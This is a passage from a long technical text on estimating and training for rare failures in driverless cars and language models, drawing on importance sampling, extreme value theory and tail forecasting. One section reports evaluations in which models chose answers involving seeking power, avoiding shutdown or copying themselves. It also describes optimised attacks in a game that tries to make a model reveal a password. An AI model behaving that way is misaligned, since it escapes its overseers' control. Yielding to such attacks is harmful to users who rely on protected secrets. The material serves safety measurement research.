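The search therefore depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict this. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid body and had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely for the network to learn from. But the agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, so the researchers trained the network on those earlier episodes, which they already had. The network predicted the probability of failure from the starting conditions and a description of the agent at that stage, including how long it had trained.

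Write f(x) for the probability of failure from starting condition x. The same start can end well or badly, depending on chance events that the tester doesn't control, and this changes the ideal sampling rule to

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · √f(x)

Relative to how often each comes up in ordinary testing, a start that always leads to failure should be chosen ten times as often as one that leads to failure 1% of the time. Where f is always 0 or 1, the square root changes nothing and the rule is the same as before. To apply it, the tester draws starting conditions at random, keeps each with probability √f(x), and simulates only the ones kept. Running the predictor on every draw takes almost no computation compared with running the simulation.

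In the second task, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks in a racing simulator, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The first two rows below give medians over five agents.

| | Driving, random tests | Driving, with predictor | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Reported saving | | 198 times | | 3,100 times |
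| Runs to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Reported saving | | 14 times | | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate, because a search ends at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover every kind. Computing time also fell by a smaller factor than the number of runs. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random tests and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was 61 times faster.

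Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a new fall. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts but could still fall from others. Developers who retest a car only on its past accidents could likewise miss the failures that remain.

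The predictor works only if earlier agents fail in similar situations to the final one. It can misjudge the final agent's overall failure rate, since overestimating every probability tenfold leaves the ranking of starting conditions and their relative sampling rates unchanged. But if late training introduces a new weakness, the earlier agents provide no examples of it. This danger is somewhat smaller because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid's predictor gave higher failure probabilities to starts unlike those in its data. The researchers also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

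The researchers could check their estimates against 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. An equivalent check would be impractical for a car that fails once in 100 million miles.

Hitting a wall is clearly a failure, but many traffic events are harder to classify. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends partly on whom it endangered. Instead of judging each event as a failure or not, the paper proposes a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates how often it falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. This measure also helps testers search for failures, because it shows which harmless runs came closest to an accident.

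### Changing the traffic at every step

Uesato's method chooses only how a run begins, but danger in traffic often builds up over several moves. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, change the simulation at every step. Their method, accelerated policy evaluation, treats everything outside the agent's control as an opponent that tries to bring about the rare event. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. The ideal opponent changes the probability of each move as follows:

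altered probability = ordinary probability · v(state after the move) / v(current state)

Suppose the current chance of a crash is 0.1%. In ordinary traffic, the driver ahead brakes hard 1% of the time, and hard braking raises the chance of a crash to 5%. In the altered traffic, the driver brakes hard with probability 0.01 · 0.05 / 0.001, or 50%.

Each step has a weight of v(current state) divided by v(next state). When the tester multiplies these weights along a run, every value cancels except the first and the last. The last is 1, because failure is certain once it has happened, so every run would end in failure with a weight of v(start), the probability the tester wants. Since v is unknown, the method begins with a rough guess and improves both its estimate of v and the opponent as it runs. Xu and colleagues show that both converge to the right values in worlds small enough to store v in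 a table. For larger worlds, learned models replace the table.

They first tested the method on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid moving lava. The agent failed about 4 times in 1,000. The new method's estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing, a 35-fold reduction. But the new method's episodes were longer. In time steps, which better reflect the amount of computation, it needed 8,884 instead of 78,300, a ninefold reduction. An estimate counted as settled when it had moved by less than 1% over the last 2,000 steps, so one that missed a whole kind of failure could also settle.

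In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a similar quantity, criticality, as the probability that a safety-critical event will occur within a given time. They observe that existing predictors tend to be too cautious or to overlook real dangers, and they train their own in stages, increasing the proportion of critical cases at each stage.

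As with the meteor, an event can be very likely or very severe without causing any avoidable loss. Builders can measure avoidable loss separately in a simulator by returning to the same moment, trying each possible action many times and comparing the average losses.

### The curse of rarity

Teaching a network to create dangerous traffic is itself a learning problem with rare events. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that this kind of problem holds back driverless cars more than any particular shape of the long tail does. A network learns by averaging over a batch of examples to find the gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters. If one moment in a million is critical, only about one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 moments will contain a critical one. The other batches push the parameters in more or less random directions.

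Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient, one from all the data and one that sets the contribution of every non-critical moment to zero. If critical moments make up a share ρ of the data, then

variance with all the data ≥ (1/ρ) · variance with critical moments only

When ρ is one in a million, the noise has at least a million times the variance. The result assumes that non-critical moments contribute nothing on average and that the size of a contribution doesn't depend on whether the moment is critical. The second assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are nearly random. Liu and Feng describe the growth in variance as exponential, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Making events ten times as rare raises the variance tenfold.

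The problem also gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer events to learn from. Discarding the dull moments removes noise but adds no information. Someone who finds one critical moment in a million still has only one example, so a simulator also has to produce more critical moments.

Feng, Sun and colleagues combined the two in dense reinforcement learning, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the vehicles around the test car to create danger, using only the safety-critical moments of each simulated drive. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, the training removes the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. The researchers reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real car on highway and urban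 test tracks while feeding it virtual traffic, so that its brakes and steering had to respond to the simulated vehicles.

Changing only a few moments also limits the variance of importance sampling. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, the earlier version of Liu and Feng's argument, notes that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If changing one variable multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5, then changing 20 independent variables multiplies it by more than 3,300. For this reason, most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

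The results of training depend heavily on which moments count as critical. According to the earlier version, training needs near misses in which the car got away safely as well as crashes. The safety measure can also leave out moments that matter. If a driver's choice of lane made a crash possible ten seconds later, but the measure rated that moment as harmless, the training data will not include it.

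### Generated traffic and generated worlds

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a recent system that generates dangerous traffic. It starts with scenes from Waymo's open motion dataset and gives other traffic new paths that lower the test car's reward. If J is the reward the car would earn against a given path, ADV-0 aims for

new probability ∝ ordinary probability · exp(−J/τ)

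τ sets how aggressive the traffic is. With τ = 1, a path that lowers the car's reward by 2 extra units becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. If τ is very small, ADV-0 nearly always selects the path that is worst for the car, while a very large τ leaves traffic almost unchanged. As the car learns, ADV-0 retrains its generator on the car's latest weaknesses.

Because the system targets the car's whole reward and not just collisions, it also finds scenes where the car stalls at an intersection or strays from its route.

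A driving agent trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 16.8% of scenes with recorded traffic, 40.7% with traffic generated by ADV-0, and 69.6% with traffic from a simpler, hand-written method. The higher crash rate does not make the hand-written method better, because no driver could avoid a vehicle that swerves into the car at the last moment. A fairer comparison would count only the crashes the agent could have avoided by acting differently.

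Other generators simulate the car's sensor data as well as the traffic. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera images and lidar data. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 learned from a huge collection of videos, so the adapted model can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, by placing roads and vehicles, or by changing what the car does.

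The last of these controls lets engineers replay a recorded drive with a different decision. Waymo suggests using it to check whether a car that yielded could safely have been more confident. Engineers could also use it to estimate avoidable loss, for example by replaying a drive in which the car slowed down for flood water and making it stop instead.

However, the other traffic must respond to the change. If the car brakes early in a replay of recorded traffic, the vehicle behind will stay on its recorded path and may hit the car, where a real driver would have avoided the crash. Waymo therefore considers such replays insufficient and uses simulations in which traffic reacts. The company says its Critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles.

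### Evidence that generated events resemble real ones

If the water in a simulated flood looks real but doesn't lift the car as deep water would, the car may drive through it unharmed, and the test will wrongly count as a success. Waymo calls its generated worlds hyper-realistic but publishes no measurements of how closely they match real ones. Generating a hazard also doesn't show that the car can handle it. Waymo showed its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac in February, and in April one of its cars drove into flood water in San Antonio.

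Waymo's model can convert ordinary dashcam video into simulated sensor data, and the company says scenes made this way are the most realistic. *Dash2Sim* also starts from dashcam video, and it checks its reconstructions automatically. The researchers replayed each driver's recorded path in the simulator and scored it as if a driving program had chosen it. The drivers had all passed through work zones without incident, so a low score probably means that the reconstruction or the map is wrong. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 out of 100.

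The check is strict, since difficult scenes recorded by a properly equipped fleet average only 85. It may exclude some of the most unusual work zones, and it doesn't test how other road users would have reacted if the car had acted differently.

There is no recorded drive to replay for invented traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that ADV-0's paths are less likely than ordinary ones under a model of normal traffic. That would be true of any unusual path, whether or not it could happen. The paper also reports that ADV-0's paths score about as well as other methods' paths on a measure of realism.

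The paper also derives a lower limit on the car's performance in real traffic, based on how far the generated traffic departs from the model of normal traffic. The limit is too loose to be useful. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 and a small KL divergence of 0.01 (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), the car's real reward could still fall short of its simulated reward by 14 times the largest value possible.

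Tests on real events kept out of training provide more useful evidence. The researchers selected risky scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested agents on them with reactive traffic. The shortest time to collision in a scene averaged 0.99 seconds for agents trained with ADV-0 and 0.59 seconds for agents trained on recorded traffic. The generated events were therefore similar enough to real ones to be useful for training. But the test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, and the tests were still run in a simulator.

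None of this shows whether simulated events are as frequent as real ones. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the altered simulator and the ordinary one, but not for errors in the ordinary one. If real drivers cut in sharply ten times as often as simulated drivers do, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be about ten times too low, no matter how many simulations the tester runs. Builders can check the simulator's rates of harsh braking and near misses against the fleet's records, because these events are common enough to count. Rates of severe crashes are much harder to check this way.

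### Dividing the effort between search and random runs

A search can also find failures that will almost certainly never happen. For example, a crash that requires three independent events, each occurring in one trip in 10,000, would happen once in a trillion trips. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week would encounter it about once in 38,000 years. Builders can use importance weights to recover each failure's ordinary frequency, which they can then put into the formula for the value of preparing. Scenes created from a written description don't come with this frequency. Someone who uses a world model to generate a scene with an elephant can learn how the car responds to elephants, but needs another source to estimate how often it will encounter one.

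Random runs produce failures in proportion to their frequency, at least as the simulator represents it, and they help bound the probability of the failures a search missed. If 30 million random runs produce no kind of failure that the search had missed, the combined probability of all undiscovered kinds is probably below one in 10 million per run. It therefore makes sense to use search to find failures to fix and to reserve many random runs for checking how likely the remaining failures are.

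Neither method can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. A simulator with only one robotaxi, for example, could never have produced the queue of 4 July. Adding more robotaxis is easy once somebody thinks of it. Builders can estimate the share of new kinds of failure that the simulator cannot produce by checking each new kind that occurs on the road. If it could not have produced 6 of the last 20, then about 30% of new kinds are impossible to find by searching it, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

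## Estimating the chance of extreme events from milder ones

A fleet of cars that has never had a head-on collision may still have recorded thousands of times when a car came within two seconds of one. If these near misses become steadily rarer as the margin shrinks, statisticians can extend the trend to a margin of zero to estimate how often a collision would happen. This method needs far fewer runs than random testing and, unlike importance sampling, doesn't require producing a collision.

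### The shapes a tail can take

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a quantity, such as the highest river level in a century. The average of many independent values tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution they came from. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the largest of many values. If the values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, the distribution of the largest value, after suitable rescaling, can settle on only three types of curve. It settles only if the upper end of the original distribution is regular enough.

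One way to use the theorem is to divide a record into blocks, such as years, and fit a curve to the largest value in each. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) notes that this can waste data, because it discards everything else in the block. The peaks-over-threshold method instead keeps every value above a threshold u. If u is high enough, the chance that a value already above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

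P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ · y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The table uses σ = 1.

| Type of tail | ξ | Excess above 1 | Excess above 5 | Excess above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | −0.25 | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 37% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Heavy, like a power law | 0.5 | 44% | 8.2% | 2.8% |

With a hundred values above the threshold, it would be hard to distinguish the first two rows by counting how many values exceed it by more than 1. Yet an excess above 10 is impossible in the first row, happens once in 22,000 cases in the second, and once in 36 in the third. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

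A threshold set too low includes ordinary events that follow a different curve, while one set too high leaves few events to fit. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) warns that an arbitrary choice can bias the result. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that the method also assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed, and a good threshold doesn't remove that assumption.

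### Predicting crashes from near misses

Traffic engineers have long used near misses to estimate how often crashes happen. An older technique multiplied the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. Extreme value theory instead uses a curve fitted to how close each near miss came to being a crash.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested this at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, using a driving model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. For each near miss, they recorded the shortest time to collision and made it negative, so that larger values meant more danger and zero meant a crash. They then fitted the peaks-over-threshold formula to these values and extended it to zero to forecast crashes.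 They compared the forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023 and checked whether each forecast fell within the 95% confidence interval for the junction's true crash rate. The last row below is a simple guess, added for comparison.

| Forecasting method | Forecasts within the interval | Average error, in crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, with a separate fit for each simulated hour | 5 of 5 | 0.61 |
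| Near misses, with one fit for all five hours | 3 of 5 | 0.56 |
| Count of simulated crashes | 0 of 5 | 9,811 |
| One crash a year at every junction | 4 of 5 | 0.53 |

The simulator reproduced near misses much more accurately than crashes. It produced no crashes at some junctions, but its count at another implied 47,304 crashes a year, when the true figure was 2.67. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained many near misses but few or no crashes. Extrapolating from near misses gave far better forecasts because it used only events that the simulator could imitate.

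The five-out-of-five result is less impressive than it sounds, because the five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes between them, which makes the intervals wide. For a junction with one crash a year, any forecast from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as correct. Guessing one crash a year for every junction gives a slightly lower average error than either fit, although one would need crash records to know that this was a sensible guess. At one junction, the curve fitted to all five hours ended about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, so the forecast was zero crashes, but the junction had two in three years.

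The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. The simulations used morning rush-hour traffic, but the calculation scaled the result up to every hour of the year. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the number of near misses that passed the threshold, which would normally be multiplied by the chance that each becomes a crash.

Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, estimated crash rates from real near misses. They filmed three junctions in Queensland, Australia, for four weekdays and took the most dangerous rear-end near miss in each traffic-light cycle. Their average estimates fell within the confidence intervals for the recorded crashes. They also mention an earlier study of freeway lane changes whose estimates had relatively high errors. Near misses can therefore give a rough but not precise crash rate before enough crashes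 have happened to measure it directly.

### Forecasting the worst query from the ten riskiest

Language models present the same difficulty on a larger scale. A developer may test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses the smaller set of queries to forecast the risk in the larger one.

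Their method relies on the fact that a language model usually picks its words at random, according to probabilities it computes. The same query can therefore produce a harmless answer many times and an unwanted one occasionally. Each query has some probability p of producing the unwanted output, and a query with a p of one in a million is a kind of near miss. Jones and colleagues convert this probability to a score:

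score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. If the scores have an exponential tail, then for high values of s

log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a · s + b

where a and b are constants. The researchers score all the test queries, fit this straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it to rarer queries.

For example, if the top 1 in 100 queries has p = 10^−6 and the top 1 in 1,000 has p = 10^−4, the score rises by 0.405 for each tenfold increase in rarity.

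| Rarity of query | Score | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest query would have about a 1.7% chance of producing the unwanted output. Extrapolating log p itself linearly would have given 100% for that query, and an impossible 10,000% for the riskiest query in a million.

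Small errors in the test data affect the forecast more the further the line extends. The forecast would be 6.1% if p for the top 1 in 1,000 were three times as high, and 0.3% if it were a third as high.

Jones and colleagues give a heuristic reason to expect an exponential tail, based on how language models' errors fall with more training, but the main support is experimental. They generated up to 100,000 queries for harmful information on each of 19 topics, then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases.

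For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that the scores of all the test queries follow a bell curve. Its forecasts of the highest p were too low in 72% of cases. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes part of the straight-line method's caution to the standard way of estimating how rare each test score is, which tends to raise the forecast.

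The researchers also forecast the share of queries with p above a chosen level and the chance that at least one output in a whole deployment would be unwanted. The second can be high even if no single query is risky. With 100,000 queries that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%. The table converts the paper's average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
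|---|---|---|
| Highest p of any query | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen p | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output | 19 times | 330 times |

The average error was a factor of 47, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 reduced the average error about fivefold.

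In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful answer, written in advance. Calculating this takes little compute but ignores other wordings of the answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telltale word. In that experiment, forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

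The team also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave a model sets of instructions like those a developer might write for a sales or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Across all questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Where no test instructions had made the unwanted answer the likelier one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

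### Estimating probabilities too low to sample

Jones and colleagues need a value of p for every test query, which can take a lot of computation to obtain. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests several models on 313 harmful requests. One model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

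To avoid taking so many samples, they altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. This let them estimate a p of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording could change p by several orders of magnitude, so a low p for one wording of a query is weak evidence that p is low for another.

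Angell and colleagues then used some queries to predict the highest p among others, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably new versions of requests already in the test set. The unseen set was also little more than twice as large as the test set. This made the task much easier than forecasting for a deployment a thousand times the size of the test set.

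Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem they call low-probability estimation. They fixed a distribution of inputs and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next word or word fragment would be a particular rare one. Their models were small enough to run on more than four billion random inputs, which gave nearly exact probabilities to check the estimates against. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each method about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the chosen output.

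Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected the estimate for the bias the search introduced. Activation extrapolation fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimated how often they would reach the region that produces the rare output. One version of extrapolation split each set of values into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 real examples into about four billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally better. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling fails if the search can't find any input that triggers the output.

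Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Recombining two parts of the model's internal values avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. If each of six stages keeps the most extreme 10% of cases from the stage before, the last stage contains one-in-a-million cases, although no stage involves an event rarer than 1 in 10.

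The staged method usually performed best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

All these experiments used small models and single words or word fragments. Methods for larger systems still have trouble with rare events. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how common various behaviours will be by simulating a model's deployment, but the simulation loses resolution for sufficiently rare events.

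### When the line points to the wrong place

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and they say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. In practice, people who want harmful answers will change their queries once the old ones stop working. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of such a mismatch, using a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. When the test queries came only from the mildest of several types of attack, the average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

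The sample must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top 10%, which may still include fairly ordinary queries, whereas the ten highest of 10,000 are the top 0.1%. Developers can check for this by forecasting from part of their test set and comparing the result with the rest, but this can't show whether the line bends beyond the range of the test set. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, about a thousand times larger than the largest they tested.

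A third assumption is that severe events have the same causes as mild ones. Suppose a driverless car's near misses all come from braking slightly late for vehicles it has detected. A model fitted to these near misses might correctly forecast one collision from late braking per 100 million miles. But if the car also fails to detect a stopped truck once in 10 million miles and hits it at full speed, the true collision rate is 11 times the forecast. The forecast is too low because failing to detect a truck may produce no near misses, whereas late braking produces many for every crash.

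The same thing can happen with queries. Suppose that, in the example above, one query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing no such query, in which case the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%. But the deployment would contain about five such queries, so the highest p would almost certainly be at least 50%.

Schwarzer and Niekum built two tests of this kind. In the password game, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of queries, so a test set of 44 queries usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In the other test, an agent had to cross a grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. As intended, the forecasts were too low in both tests.

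Jones and colleagues also tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Their 34% therefore applies to the queries they generated, and a developer can't assume that forecasts for other prompts will overestimate the risk.

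Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In their two main tests, this cut the average squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the model's highest probability of revealing a password rose from 11% to over 50%.

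### Events that nobody has named

All of these methods estimate how often an already specified event occurs, so they cannot be used to discover new kinds of events. Before fitting anything, someone has to decide that collisions matter and that time to collision measures how close a car came to one, or write down which outputs from a language model would be harmful.

A fleet that tracked only its time to collision with other vehicles could have forecast crashes very well and still had no warning of the accident in San Antonio, where a car drove into flood water. The cars that blocked intersections on 4 July would have looked especially safe on this measure because they were standing still. The missing-mass estimate has the opposite limitation, since it gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind but doesn't identify that kind. Once flood water is known to be a hazard, builders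 can record the water's depth each time a car drives through it, and use the shallow crossings to estimate how often a car will meet water deep enough to carry it away.

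## Training on rare events without losing the common ones

Even when builders have recorded or simulated thousands of rare events that call for a response, the agent can still fail to learn from them. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so a rare case has little influence. The agent also tends to forget what it learned from a rare case, because thousands of updates on other cases partly overwrite it before the case comes up again.

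In a simple model of overwriting, each encounter with a rare case closes 10% of the gap between the agent's current skill at handling that case and full skill, and each update on anything else erases 0.1% of the skill. The skill then settles at a level that depends on how often the case comes up.

| Updates between encounters | Skill just before each encounter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 49% |
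| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.001% |

Longer training doesn't help, because the agent forgets as much between rare events as it learns from each one. Real networks don't learn and forget this regularly, and training on common cases can also help an agent handle rare ones.

### Three worlds with skewed experience

Chan and colleagues built three simulated worlds to measure how much agents neglect rare cases. Zipf's Playroom contains the lifting task described earlier and a second task, putting a named object in the right place. In the lifting task, the frequencies of the 50 objects follow a power law so steep that the agent must lift one of the ten rarest in only about one training episode in 1,800. Zipf's Labyrinth has 30 tasks in 3D mazes. Zipf's Gridworld has 20 flat maps with 20 objects each, and some maps and target objects come up far more often than others.

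The table gives scores for the standard agent, which learned with the IMPALA algorithm, except that the Playroom training scores are ranges over nearly all the agents tested. The Labyrinth scores are fractions of human performance.

| World | Training mix | All cases equally often | Rarest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.97–1.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting | 0.97–0.99 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
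| Labyrinth | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

Each lifting episode has three objects, so choosing at random would score 0.33. The agent had learned something about the rare objects, but much less than you would expect from its training score. In the Labyrinth, it did no worse on the six rarest tasks than on the average task, so rarity alone doesn't determine how well an agent does.

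The skew in the data was enough to cause the gap, even without the agent's exploration affecting what it experienced. Chan and colleagues tested this with a simpler task, in which the agent had to approach one of two objects. A classifier that only had to label the correct side scored 0.64 on rare objects, compared with 0.66 for the agent.

The most successful change in the lifting task was making the network also reconstruct the current image and instruction from its internal state, which raised the score on rare objects from 0.59 to 0.66. Reconstruction lets the network learn from a rare object even when the agent earns no reward. Reconstructing images alone raised the rare score in Gridworld from 0.24 to 0.29, but neither version made much difference in the Labyrinth. With only three runs per condition, small differences between agents may be due to chance.

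Later researchers have used the Gridworld for other purposes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) calculated limits on how well an agent can perform when it has a prior belief about the skew and must choose from a fixed set of policies. Two studies from 2025 gave agents access to stored episodes, an idea that is easier to understand after the simpler remedies.

### Reweighting

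The most direct way to make rare cases count for more is to draw them more often or multiply their effect on each update, but builders first have to decide what the agent should optimise. If they draw a case more often and correct for this with importance-sampling weights, training may become more or less noisy, but the best policy stays the same. This is right if the reward already reflects how much harm a failure does. Without the correction, a case drawn ten times as often counts ten times as much. Builders may want that if the reward understates the harm, or if the network otherwise fails to learn the case at all.

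Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, worked out the corrected version for a simulator whose rate of rare events can be changed. If ε is the true chance of a rare event at each step and ε̂ is its chance in the simulator, then

weight of a rare event = ε / ε̂

weight of an ordinary event = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂)

The method adjusts ε̂, the fraction of simulated steps that contain a rare event, until it matches the share of the total expected value that comes from rare events. If an event that happens once in 1,000 steps accounts for half of the expected loss, it should take up half of the simulated steps. Each rare event then has a weight of 0.002, and each ordinary step has a weight of 1.998.

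One test of the method used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, where broken links were rare but very costly. The method raised the daily chance of a failure from 0.00896 to 0.155, about 17 times the true rate. Its estimate of the network's long-term value settled quickly, while learning at the true rate gave erratic estimates that took much longer to reach the same value.

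The method requires the rare event's true rate and assumes that the agent's actions don't affect it. That assumption fits a truck shedding its load better than a traffic jam caused by robotaxis. Frank and colleagues used the method only to evaluate a fixed policy, although an agent needs such estimates to improve its policy.

Builders can't make emergencies more frequent in recordings, so they sometimes give the few they have very large weights. Suppose a million recorded moments include 1,000 emergencies, and each emergency gets a weight of 1,000 while each ordinary moment gets a weight of 1, so that the two groups count about equally overall. In batches of 1,000 moments, 37% of batches contain no emergency, 37% contain one, and 26% contain more. The total weight of the emergencies therefore varies from batch to batch between 0, 1,000, 2,000 and more, while the total weight of the ordinary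 moments stays near 1,000.

Statisticians measure the resulting noise by the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally noisy average:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If a batch has one emergency with a weight of 1,000 and 999 ordinary moments with a weight of 1 each, its effective sample size is 1,999² / 1,000,999, or about 4. The weighted average therefore has about 250 times the variance it would have if all 1,000 moments had equal weights.

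The same weight magnifies wrong labels. Suppose the recordings include 3,000 moments with a drifting plastic bag, and 3 of them are wrongly labeled "emergency, brake", which would normally be an excellent error rate. At a weight of 1,000 each, the 3 wrong labels have a total weight of 3,000, while the 2,997 correct ones have a total weight of 2,997. An agent that learned to match the weighted data would brake for about half of all bags.

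Builders can limit both problems by capping the weight. A cap of 30 raises the effective size of the same batch from 4 to about 560 and cuts the wrong labels' share of the evidence about bags to 3%. But it also cuts the emergencies' share of the batch's total weight from half to 3%.

Another option is to draw each emergency 1,000 times as often without extra weight. This removes the jumps between batches but magnifies the effect of wrong labels just as much. The agent also sees the same 1,000 emergencies over and over, which makes them easier to memorise. Guillen-Perez's reduction in collisions suggests that more moderate oversampling can still work.

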